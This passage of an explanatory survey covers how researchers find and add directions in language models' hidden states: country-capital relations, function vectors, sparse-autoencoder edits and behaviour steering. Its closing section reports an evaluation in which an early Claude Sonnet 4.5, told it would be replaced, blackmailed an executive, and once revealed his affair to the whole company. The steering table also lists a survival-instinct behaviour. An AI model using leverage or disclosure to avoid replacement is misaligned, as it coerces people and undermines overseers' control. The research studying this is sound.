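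The step is also less general than the example suggests. In GPT-J, a similar vector for capitalising words worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and past tenses had much weaker effects. Merullo and colleagues found signs of the mechanism only in one-to-one relations. When they asked GPT-2 Medium for a country's official language, a person's nationality or an animal's kind, the subject did not rise to the top of the intermediate predictions before the answer appeared. The model still got 71% of the languages right, so it presumably finds them in another way. The evidence for this limit comes only from the intermediate predictions, not from attempts to transplant a vector for languages.

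The model also skips the step when the answer is already in the prompt. If an earlier sentence gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland, *Warsaw* appears several layers sooner, probably because attention copies it. Removing feedforward networks from the top layers therefore impairs recall from memory far more than copying.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, tried to explain why training would produce such a step. In layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, they found that a country's vector plus the saved vector lands near the vector for its capital. Their theory gives both words a part *b* for the specific country, and gives the capital a full share of a part *a* for the task:

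country = 0.1*a* + *b*, capital = *a* + *b*

Adding *a* to the country gives 1.1*a* + *b*, which is nearly the capital. Bu and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on questions and answers learns to retrieve *a* and add it. The same kind of model trained only on lists of word pairs memorises the specific parts instead. The proof assumes that words have this structure, so it can't explain where the structure comes from. They also limit their claim to some factual questions with one-token answers.

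### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation in attention heads instead. When a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then gives an eleventh country, the model has to infer the task from the examples. Attention carries information between tokens, so some heads should carry information about the task to the end of the prompt.

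To find these heads, Todd and colleagues recorded each head's output at the last token and averaged it over 100 prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task, and restored one head's average output at a time. If this made the right answer more probable, the head had probably been carrying the task. They repeated the test over 18 tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest average effect, out of 448 in GPT-J. The function vector for capitals is the sum of these heads' average outputs on capital prompts:

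function vector = average output of head 1 + … + average output of head 10

The same ten heads serve for every task, and only their averages differ.

Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contained a country but no examples, and added the vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. GPT-J then gave the right capital 83.2% of the time. Across six varied tasks, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The vectors also work in ordinary text. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital vector added, it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

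A function vector might simply raise the scores of all capitals, as the GPT-2 vector seems to. Comparing the capital vector with GPT-J's unembedding vectors gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid as the top words, which fits this explanation. To test it, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that raise the scores of the same words by the same amounts, and used them in place of the originals.

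| Task (GPT-J, no examples) | Function vector | Matches its top 100 words | Matches its scores for all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Substitutes built from a list of favoured words worked best on the capitals task, although the results varied widely between runs. Even there, they performed well below the original function vector, which must therefore contain something besides that list.

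The choice of layer gives better evidence that function vectors do more than adjust word scores. A vector that only adjusted word scores should work at least as well near the end of the model, where Merullo and colleagues inserted theirs, but function vectors have almost no effect there. They seem to depend on the later layers to carry out the task, much as the examples in a prompt do.

A function vector works more like an instruction than an offset, so it can also make a model produce a word's opposite. A function vector that produces capitals is therefore evidence that the model represents the task compactly, but not that the offsets from countries to capitals are parallel.

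Function vectors have some arithmetic of their own. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item, copy the last item or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these three tasks to make one for the capital of the last item:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

This is a parallelogram whose corners are tasks. With the combined vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. But the same method reached only 6% accuracy when the task was to translate the last word into French, compared with 45% for ten examples, and its accuracy for opposites was also below 10%.

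### How much one task vector can carry

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the task vector, a simpler relative of the function vector. A task vector is the whole hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". Researchers insert it at the arrow of a new prompt. Dong and colleagues propose that it acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt.

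Their theory uses a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Given examples that pair inputs x₁, …, xₙ with outputs y₁, …, yₙ, one layer of such a network answers a new input x with a vector proportional to

y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)

Each example's output counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the new one. A blended example has a single input x\* and a single output y\*, which leaves only

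y\*(x\* · x)

Every answer is now a multiple of y\*. Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter, so that *a* becomes *A* and *A* becomes *a*. The vectors for *a* and *A* must then both be multiples of y\*, and applying the rule twice must return the original letter. This works only if the two vectors are equal or exact negatives of each other. A single task vector should therefore fail on tasks that map in both directions.

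Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B:

| Task | Task vector, forwards | Task vector, backwards | Task vector, both mixed | Ten examples, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present and past | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |

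The result is clearest for letter case, because the model does the mixed task perfectly when the examples are in the prompt. With the task vector, it often produces the right letter in the wrong case. For translation and verbs, accuracy falls on the mixed task even with the examples in the prompt, so part of the failure comes from the task's difficulty.

The opposites task also runs in both directions, but the task vector reached 73% on it, compared with 83% for the examples. Dong and colleagues say this fits their theory because the vectors for a word and its opposite could be negatives of each other, though they don't measure whether this is true.

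Taken literally, the formula also can't explain how a model names the capitals of different countries. If every answer is a multiple of the same y\*, Paris, Madrid and Beijing can all be right answers only if their vectors lie on one line. Yet real models given a single vector name many capitals correctly. The formula may describe how the examples specify a task, but the facts must come from other parts of the model.

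The comparison with a real example also gave mixed results. On knowledge questions, Llama-13B scored 68.8% with a task vector and no examples, and 69.5% with one example and no vector, as one would expect if the two were equivalent. On grammatical tasks, however, the vector scored 85.2% and the single example only 56.2%, possibly because a blend of ten examples specifies the task better than any one of them. Inserting a different vector at each arrow of a prompt with four examples raised accuracy on the two-way tasks only slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

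### Replacing one country with another

All these experiments keep the country fixed and change the relation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the country as well in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they used a ready-made dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer.

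A country is unlikely to correspond to one feature, so the researchers looked for groups of features. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and then chose the relevant groups by hand. For each country, they kept only the features that appeared in questions about its capital, currency and language. The standard automatic descriptions of the features were unreliable. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

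With the prompt "The capital city of China is", Gemma gave *Beijing* a probability of 97%. When Deng and colleagues set the China features to zero, the top answers became *Madrid* (39%), *Warsaw* (10%) and *Rome* (9.5%). The model still named capitals, but not China's. When they set the features for capitals to zero instead, the top words were *the* and *China*, and *Beijing* fell to 6.4%. The model therefore handles the country and the relation at least partly separately.

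To switch from France to Spain, one sets the France features to zero and raises the activations of the Spain features by a fixed fraction of their maximum. Apart from the SAE's own errors, this changes the hidden state at each layer to

old hidden state − France features + Spain features

The edit is thus an offset from France to Spain that differs in each layer, and the size of its France part depends on the prompt. Because the edit changes a group of features across many layers, its success can't show that a single France–Spain offset exists.

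Deng and colleagues tested the edits on ten countries and three relations, using questions worded differently from the prompts they had used to find the groups.

| What changes | Gemma 2 2B, groups | Gemma 2 2B, strongest single feature | Gemma 2 9B, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% | 93% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 92% |

For example, switching the country to Nigeria changed the answer about China's language to *English*, followed by *Yoruba* and the beginning of *Hausa*. The single-feature results are high enough to suggest that one direction contains much of the information, but using the full groups adds 10 to 15 percentage points.

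In the smaller model, switching to France worked every time and switching to Spain worked 78% of the time. In the larger model, the rates were 78% for France and 96% for Spain, so neither country seems to be harder in general. When the relation changed as well, switching to either country worked 98% of the time in the smaller model. These figures are averages over nine starting countries, and there is no separate result for switching from France to Spain.

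The currency questions can't test that switch, because France, Spain and Germany all use the euro, so an edit that did nothing would still count as a success. The language questions have the same problem for Nigeria, Britain and the United States, where the accepted answer is always English. These cases make up 12 of the 270 country switches, too few to change the average much.

A more serious weakness is that the method is sensitive to the strength of the edit. Raising the new country's features by 10% of their maximum gave the 96% success rate, but the rate was 87% at 5%, 54% at 20%, and 22% at 25%. Deng and colleagues chose the strengths that scored best on the same questions they used for their reported results, so the published averages are probably somewhat too high.

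Changing both country and relation was least reliable for currencies. In the smaller model, switches to the Japanese currency succeeded 22% of the time, and switches to the Polish and Russian currencies succeeded 50% of the time. In most failures on these country questions, the answer was the right kind of fact for the wrong country, often the one in the prompt. In one case, switching from China's language to Nigeria's capital made *Lagos*, Nigeria's largest city, more likely than the capital, *Abuja*.

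The method did much worse on verbs, succeeding 48% of the time at switching to a different verb and 23% at switching to a different operation. The edits almost never made the model produce a synonym, an opposite or a past tense when the prompt asked for something else. Function vectors can make a model produce opposites and past tenses, so Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads are a better place to find these relations.

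### What the country switch shows

Typing *Spain* instead of *France* in the prompt would also change all three answers. If the internal edit has the same effect as retyping the word, the model's later layers then look up Spain's capital, currency and language as usual. The switch would work wherever Paris and Madrid were in the space. The experiment therefore supports a common France–Spain change in how the model represents the subject, but it doesn't show that the answers form a parallelogram with the countries.

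These edits still establish more than a probe could. Removing the China features lowers the probability of Beijing, so the answer depends on at least some of them. Adding Nigeria's features produces facts about Nigeria, so they are enough to redirect the answer, at least once China's are gone. The edits are also fairly specific, since removing the features for one country question left accuracy on the others almost perfect and lowered accuracy on word translation only to 93%.

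The position of the features also fits what Merullo and colleagues saw in GPT-2 Medium, where the country appeared before the capital. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, while the relation groups lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. The similar order in two models is suggestive, but the methods differ, and a feedforward output is hard to compare with a group of features.

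It is harder to tell whether the model normally uses these features in the same way, because an edit can produce the expected word even when it pushes the hidden state into a region that ordinary text never reaches. The edits work only within a narrow range of strengths, which suggests that this is a real risk. The SAEs also replace each hidden state with an approximation, so the experiments run on a slightly altered model.

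### Changing a step that the prompt leaves out

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features for Dallas, followed by features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce *Austin*. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to *Sacramento*.

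The question doesn't mention Texas, so the model must have inferred it, and the edit shows that the answer depends on it. The edit is therefore stronger evidence for a separate representation of place than switching a country named in the prompt. It doesn't rule out a direct association between Dallas and Austin as well, since the California features could outweigh that association.

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method the researchers used to find these features. The method builds a replacement model in which a more interpretable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, approximates the original model's feedforward networks. The researchers can then graph how features influence one another on a given prompt. The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way, so it is essential to check the graph by intervening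 on the original model.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, several groups have since re-implemented the method. One open library supports the small models Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B. Researchers have also steered the step from city to state using small sets of ordinary neurons, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a learned dictionary.

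Deng and colleagues had less success when they applied their method to transcoders. Switching the target language of a translation worked about 27% of the time, compared with 98% with SAEs. For some prompts, they could remove essentially all the most active features without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to information that the transcoder doesn't capture, which passes through as error. So a convincing replacement in one example doesn't guarantee that the method will find the relevant features in another.

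### Switching between French and Spanish

A change from French to Spanish is closer to a single concept than a change from France to Spain. Deng and colleagues tested the language change on single words. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the French word for *love*, set the features for French to zero and raised those for Spanish, and the top answer became *amor*. The reverse edit gave *amour*. Over 11 words, switches to Spanish succeeded every time and switches to French succeeded 95% of the time. These rates include switches from German. Changing both the word and the language succeeded 64% of the time on average across the three languages.

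In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the language of Gemma 2 9B's output by adjusting one feature in one layer. They ran the model on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and looked for the features whose average activation at the last token differed most between the two languages. Adding that difference to one feature was often enough to make the model continue an English sentence in another language. For example, it continued "Artificial intelligence is important because" with "c'est le futur".

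A change of language is easier to score than a change of tone or character, because software can identify the language of a text. On 500 English prompts, Chou and colleagues compared their edit with a written request for the language, given to a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They measured meaning by the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation, and set it to zero if the continuation was in the wrong language.

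| | Spanish, edit | Spanish, request | French, edit | French, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 88.8% | 78.6% | 85.2% | 62.6% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.458 | 0.595 | 0.395 | 0.477 |

The edit produces the right language more often than the written request but seems to preserve less of the meaning. The gap in similarity is wider than it appears in the table, because failures count as zero and the written request fails more often. Dividing by the share of successes gives an average similarity of about 0.76 for the written request in both languages, compared with 0.52 for the Spanish edit and 0.46 for the French one. Some of this gap may come from the difference between the two versions of the model.

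The edit's success rates are also a best case, because Chou and colleagues tried the top three features in every layer and reported the best result. The strongest effects on meaning and language came from layers 29 to 36 of 42. They started every edit from English, so they didn't test whether subtracting the French feature and adding the Spanish one would turn a French paragraph into a Spanish one.

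## How adding a concept direction changes what a model writes

Switching between French and Spanish is a convenient test because the two languages have matching words. Flattery and gloom have no such word pairs, so researchers find directions for them by comparing whole texts. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure: choosing a concept, computing a steering vector for it from hidden states, and adding that vector at certain layers while the model writes.

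### From contrasting texts to a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the version that most later work builds on. To make a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one that isn't. Make two copies of each question, and end one with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative.
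2. Run the model on every copy and record the hidden state of the answer letter at one layer.
3. Average the hidden states of each group and subtract the second mean from the first.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen strength, which is negative if the aim is less sycophancy.
5. Give the model a new prompt, and add the scaled vector to the hidden state of every token after it as the model writes.

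In symbols,

v = mean hidden state with the behaviour − mean hidden state without it

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × v

Llama 2 wrote that eating only dessert was a great idea when a user suggested it and the concept direction was added at strength 2. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and warned about sugar and fat.

The two copies of a question share all their text except the final letter, so the topic cancels in the subtraction. The difference between the letters A and B cancels only if each letter is the sycophantic answer about equally often. The hidden states always grouped by letter, and from about a third of the way through the model they also grouped by behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried adding the direction at every layer, and layer 13 of 32 had about the largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter model.

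They then measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour, on 50 new questions per behaviour. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes by its developers | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Inventing facts | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 44% | 49% | 66% |
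| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% |

Steering hardly changed the sycophancy score on the multiple-choice test, and adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered it. In free-form answers, however, GPT-4 rated the steered model as more sycophantic, so a multiple-choice test can miss an effect that appears in ordinary writing. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of steering strengths because larger ones made the text worse.

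### One pair, many pairs, a probe or a feature

The method grew out of a simpler one, activation addition, which needs only a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the scaled difference near the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

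Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which is much slower than subtraction because every vector needs a new round of optimisation. Turner and colleagues used subtraction to make a vector for weddings, and at the best layer more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings in ordinary web pages and barely changed its predictions of other sentences.

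The difference between a single pair of prompts contains everything that distinguishes them, a weakness it shares with *queen* minus *king* in word vectors. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of what is peculiar to each one. Panickssery and colleagues say that the single-pair method worked only for some behaviours and depended on the prompt's wording.

As with the average offset between countries and capitals, the difference of means doesn't depend on which text is paired with which. Matching the texts helps only by making the two groups alike in everything but the concept. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) propose a variant in which the pairing matters, because they scale each pair's difference to length 1 before adding the differences up. In a plain average, a pair whose hidden states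 are five times as far apart as another pair's counts five times as much, even if the extra distance has nothing to do with the concept. The two methods give the same direction if all the differences are equally long.

A probe's weights are another candidate for the direction to add, but a probe learns to tell two groups of texts apart, not to move a text from one group to the other. Suppose that adding a concept raises the first number of a hidden state by 2 and the second by 1, and that within each group the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 1). The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of (0.5, 4), because the second number varies so little that it separates the groups more reliably. The cosine between the two directions is 0.55. Steering with the probe's weights would change the second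 number eight times as much as the first, a combination that real texts seldom produce. Nguyen and Leng cite an experiment on truthfulness in which probe directions steered much less well than differences of means.

The last option is to add a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Learning the autoencoder's dictionary of features requires no contrasting texts, but it takes a great deal of data and computing, and someone still has to find the right feature. Chou and colleagues found their French and Spanish features by comparing average activations, so they used the difference of means to search the dictionary. Ostermann and colleagues rate methods based on differences as needing little data and computing, with mixed evidence on whether their effects carry over to new settings. They give dictionary methods the opposite ratings.

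### The effect on the next word

The effect of a steering vector is easiest to calculate at the very end of the model. There, the odds of one word to another depend only on the dot product of the final hidden state h with the difference between the words' unembedding vectors u:

P(Madrid) / P(Paris) = exp[ h · (u_Madrid − u_Paris) ]

Adding strength × v to h multiplies these odds by a fixed factor:

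new odds = old odds × exp[ strength × v · (u_Madrid − u_Paris) ]

Suppose the odds of Madrid to Paris are 1 to 9, and the dot product of the concept direction v with Madrid's unembedding vector minus Paris's is 3. Adding v at strength 1 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so they become about 20 to 9.

| Strength | Odds multiplied by | Madrid's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
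| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 20.1 | 69% |
| 2 | 403 | 98% |
| 3 | 8,103 | 99.9% |

Each step adds 3 to the logarithm of the odds, but Madrid's share rises by 59 percentage points, then 29, then 2. Steering will look weak when one answer already has nearly all the probability, even if the log-odds change by the same amount. The factor by which the odds are multiplied also depends on the length of v, so strengths from two experiments aren't comparable unless the vectors have the same length.

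Adding the vector changes every other word's score too. Suppose the odds of Lisbon to Paris start at 1 to 900, and each unit of strength raises Lisbon's score relative to Paris's by 5, compared with 3 for Madrid. At strength 2, Madrid is almost twice as likely as Lisbon, but at strength 3, Lisbon is four times as likely as Madrid. As the strength keeps growing, the word with the largest dot product with v eventually becomes the most likely, whatever the prompt was. A model steered too hard at this point in its computation would write the same word over and over.

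### Changing gender without changing language

The odds formula also gives the conditions for a steering vector without side effects. A vector that changes *king* to *queen* without changing the language must have a positive dot product with queen − king and a zero dot product with roi − king. Park and colleagues base their formal account of concept directions on these conditions.

If word pairs such as *king* and *queen* or *roi* and *reine* share an offset, the odds formula implies that the offset's direction can also serve as a probe. The dot product of that direction with the final hidden state gives the log odds of *queen* to *king*, up to a scale factor that can differ between pairs. A trained probe or a difference of means would associate French with men if the French texts in its data were mostly about men, but the offset's direction avoids this problem.

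However, the direction that reads a concept is not generally the one to add. Take a vocabulary of four words with invented unembedding vectors:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (2, 1) |
| French | roi (0, 1) | reine (2, 2) |

The gender offset is (2, 1) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (0, 1). Adding (2, 1) to the final hidden state raises the log odds of *queen* to *king* by 5, but it also raises the log odds of *roi* to *king* by 1, which multiplies the odds of French over English by about 2.7. Adding (2, 0) instead raises the log odds of *queen* to *king* by 4 and leaves those of *roi* to *king* unchanged.

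Park and colleagues get from one vector to the other by using the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each number varies over the vocabulary and how the numbers vary together. Their steering vector is

steering vector = inverse of the covariance matrix × word offset

For the four words, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4). Multiplying the inverse by (2, 1) gives (2, 0), the vector with no side effect. The same matrix defines the inner product that Park and colleagues use in place of the ordinary dot product:

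inner product of a and b = a · (inverse of the covariance matrix × b)

The new product of the gender and language offsets is (2, 0) · (0, 1) = 0, so the two concepts are at right angles under it, although their ordinary dot product is 1.

The method works if knowing a random word's language gives no information about its gender. This holds exactly for the four words but only roughly for a real vocabulary. Many inner products meet the theory's requirements, and Park and colleagues used the simplest because they had no principle for choosing among them.

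In Llama-2-7B, the directions for most of the 27 concepts were nearly at right angles to one another under this inner product. The exceptions were among related concepts, such as the ten that involve verbs and the four pairs of languages. The French-to-Spanish direction distinguished passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, but the male-to-female direction did not. Adding the French-to-Spanish vector to prompts such as "Long live the" left the odds of *queen* to *king*, and of *King* to *king*, almost unchanged.

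The steering experiment tracked only the odds among *king*, *queen* and *King*, so it could show whether the country-to-capital vector had side effects, but not whether it turns China into Beijing. By the third of four increases in the gender vector's strength, the five most likely words after "Long live the" all referred to women: *queen*, *Queen*, *lady*, *woman* and *women*.

Nguyen and Leng object that many concepts can't be defined by pairs of single words. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it makes it untrue. A pair can also represent several concepts, since *king* and *queen* are neighbouring playing cards as well as a man and a woman. Nguyen and Leng instead use contrasting texts and assume that, for each concept, the differences between the texts' hidden states scatter around one direction. This method covers concepts like truthfulness, but because it assumes that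 the direction exists, a vector obtained this way is not evidence that it does.

### Adding the vector in an earlier layer

Behavioural steering usually takes place in the middle of a model, where the odds formula is no longer exact because the vector has to pass through all the remaining layers before it affects the word scores. For a small push,

change in log odds ≈ strength × (J v) · (u_Madrid − u_Paris)

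where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers, the same matrix of derivatives that Hernandez and colleagues used to make their linear maps. J depends on the prompt, so one vector could multiply the odds by 20 in one sentence and by 2 in another. It also changes as the push gets larger.

Part of the change comes from a simple operation. Before each layer reads a hidden state, current models typically rescale it to a standard length. Suppose that the original state has length 10 and is at right angles to a steering vector of length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the sum contains these amounts of each:

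| Strength | Amount of steering vector | Amount of original state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The first 5 units of steering strength add 0.45 to the next layer's input, while the last 20 add only 0.08. Meanwhile, the information from the text shrinks to a quarter of its original size. This is probably one reason why strong steering has little further effect on the concept but makes the writing incoherent.

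A vector added at one token also affects later tokens, which copy information from it through attention. The steered words then become part of the text that the model continues. One sentence about a wedding makes another more likely, so the effect of a small vector can build up over a long answer.

### How much a stronger push adds

The log odds of an answer can follow a straight line quite closely as steering strength changes. Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements typical of a given character, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They steered the model with a difference of means and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the character. Between strengths of −1 and 1, this probability rose almost in a straight line, then flattened out.

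The curve can flatten while the vector is still working, because a constant shift in log odds produces the same shape, as in the Madrid example. The log odds kept rising roughly in proportion to the strength, up to about 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and up to 1.5 for the other two characters. At much larger strengths, this relationship no longer held.

Examples in the prompt had an effect that added to the vector's:

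log odds = a × strength + b + c × Nᵏ

N is the number of example answers in the prompt that fit the character, and a, b, c and k are numbers fitted to the data. With invented values, the formula could be 2 × strength − 4 + √N. The model would then be equally likely to give either answer after 16 examples at strength 0, but after only 4 at strength 1. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at strengths not used to fit it.

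Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and they note that it describes those averages better than it describes individual answers, as one would expect if a vector's effect varies with the prompt. The vectors also worked at only one or a few layers. The older Llama 2 results look less regular. Adding the vector for accepting developers' changes raised the log odds by 1.30, but subtracting it lowered them by only 0.48. Those figures come from probabilities averaged over just 50 questions, so they are a rough check at best.

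### Angle and length

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both the state's direction and its length, so a single strength setting controls both. The same addition also turns some states more than others. For example, if a vector of length 10 is added at right angles to a state of length 10, the cosine between the sum and the vector is 0.71. If the state has length 20, the cosine is only 0.45.

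Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of changing a hidden state's direction and changing its length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first found that the direction contains nearly all the information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes for these concepts worked about as well when every hidden state had been scaled to the same length, and probes given only the length did little better than chance.

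Length still affected the quality of the writing. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and is at right angles to the steering vector, and we want the cosine between them to be 0.7. Adding 9.8 units in the steering direction achieves this and keeps the original 10 units, but increases the state's length to 14. Rotating the state toward the steering vector gives the same cosine and keeps the length at 10, but only 7.1 units remain in the original direction. Some researchers prefer rotation because it keeps hidden states at their usual length.

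Aparin and Gaintseva found that strong rotation raised perplexity more than addition at the same angle. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated state 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the steered concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

Their explanation is that a longer vector has more room for the rest of the context. But the models they tested rescale the input to each layer, so the next layer receives practically the same input whether or not the state is 20% longer. The extra length can matter only when later layers add their output to the state, because the same addition turns a longer vector less. Perhaps this protects the text by limiting how far later layers can turn the state in the wrong direction when their input is unusual.

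When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then shrank the result to its original length, the model behaved much as it did without the shrinking, so preserving length didn't help by itself. They steered every model at a single depth, three-quarters of the way through, so the best balance of angle and length may differ at other depths.

### Traits of character

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated way to make vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. The method starts from a written definition of the trait, so nobody has to collect the contrasting texts by hand. The vector is again a difference of means. When the researchers added it, the model's answers displayed the trait. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the vector causally affects the character the model expresses.

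Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests this as a remedy when further training has accidentally changed a model's character. The researchers' own post, also called *Persona vectors*, describes steering during training to prevent such a change.

The textbook also reports an attempt to combine traits using ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. At the final layer, adding two vectors multiplies the odds by both factors. But in earlier layers the effects are not guaranteed to stay separate, and Ostermann and colleagues describe the evidence on combining steering vectors as mixed.

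### Emotions and preferences

The most detailed study of this kind in a large commercial model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the hidden states over each story, starting from the 50th token so that the emotion had time to appear. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They then removed from each vector the directions along which emotionally neutral conversations vary most, since these could reflect differences in topic or style.

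Comparing the emotion vectors with the unembedding vectors showed that they raised the scores of plausible words: *desperate*, *urgent* and *bankrupt* for the "desperate" vector, and *grief*, *tears* and *lonely* for the "sad" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

To test how adding an emotion vector affects a model's preferences, researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They used the Elo system from chess to calculate a rating for each activity from these choices. Then they repeated the comparisons, adding an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities.

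Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the increase multiplies the odds of choosing an activity by 3.4, and the decrease divides them by 5.7. The added vectors were large, half as long as a typical hidden state in each of several middle layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues had also measured how active each emotion vector was when the unsteered model read about an activity, and how well this predicted the activity's rating. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that predicted preferences best also changed them most when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85.

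### Blackmail and cheating

The same vectors affected much more complicated behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. The released version rarely does.

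| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

These rates come from adding or subtracting a vector only 5% as long as a typical hidden state. The increase from 22% to 72% multiplies the odds by about 9. If subtraction divided the odds by the same factor, the rate would fall to about 3%, which is close to the 0% observed.

A fall in the blackmail rate is weaker evidence than a rise, because adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail. Steering may reduce blackmail partly by disrupting a plan that takes many steps. But disruption can't explain the whole pattern, because adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects.

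The blackmail rate can also be a misleading measure of how well the model behaves. Adding a small amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail. Adding a larger amount reduced it, but only because the model told the entire company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

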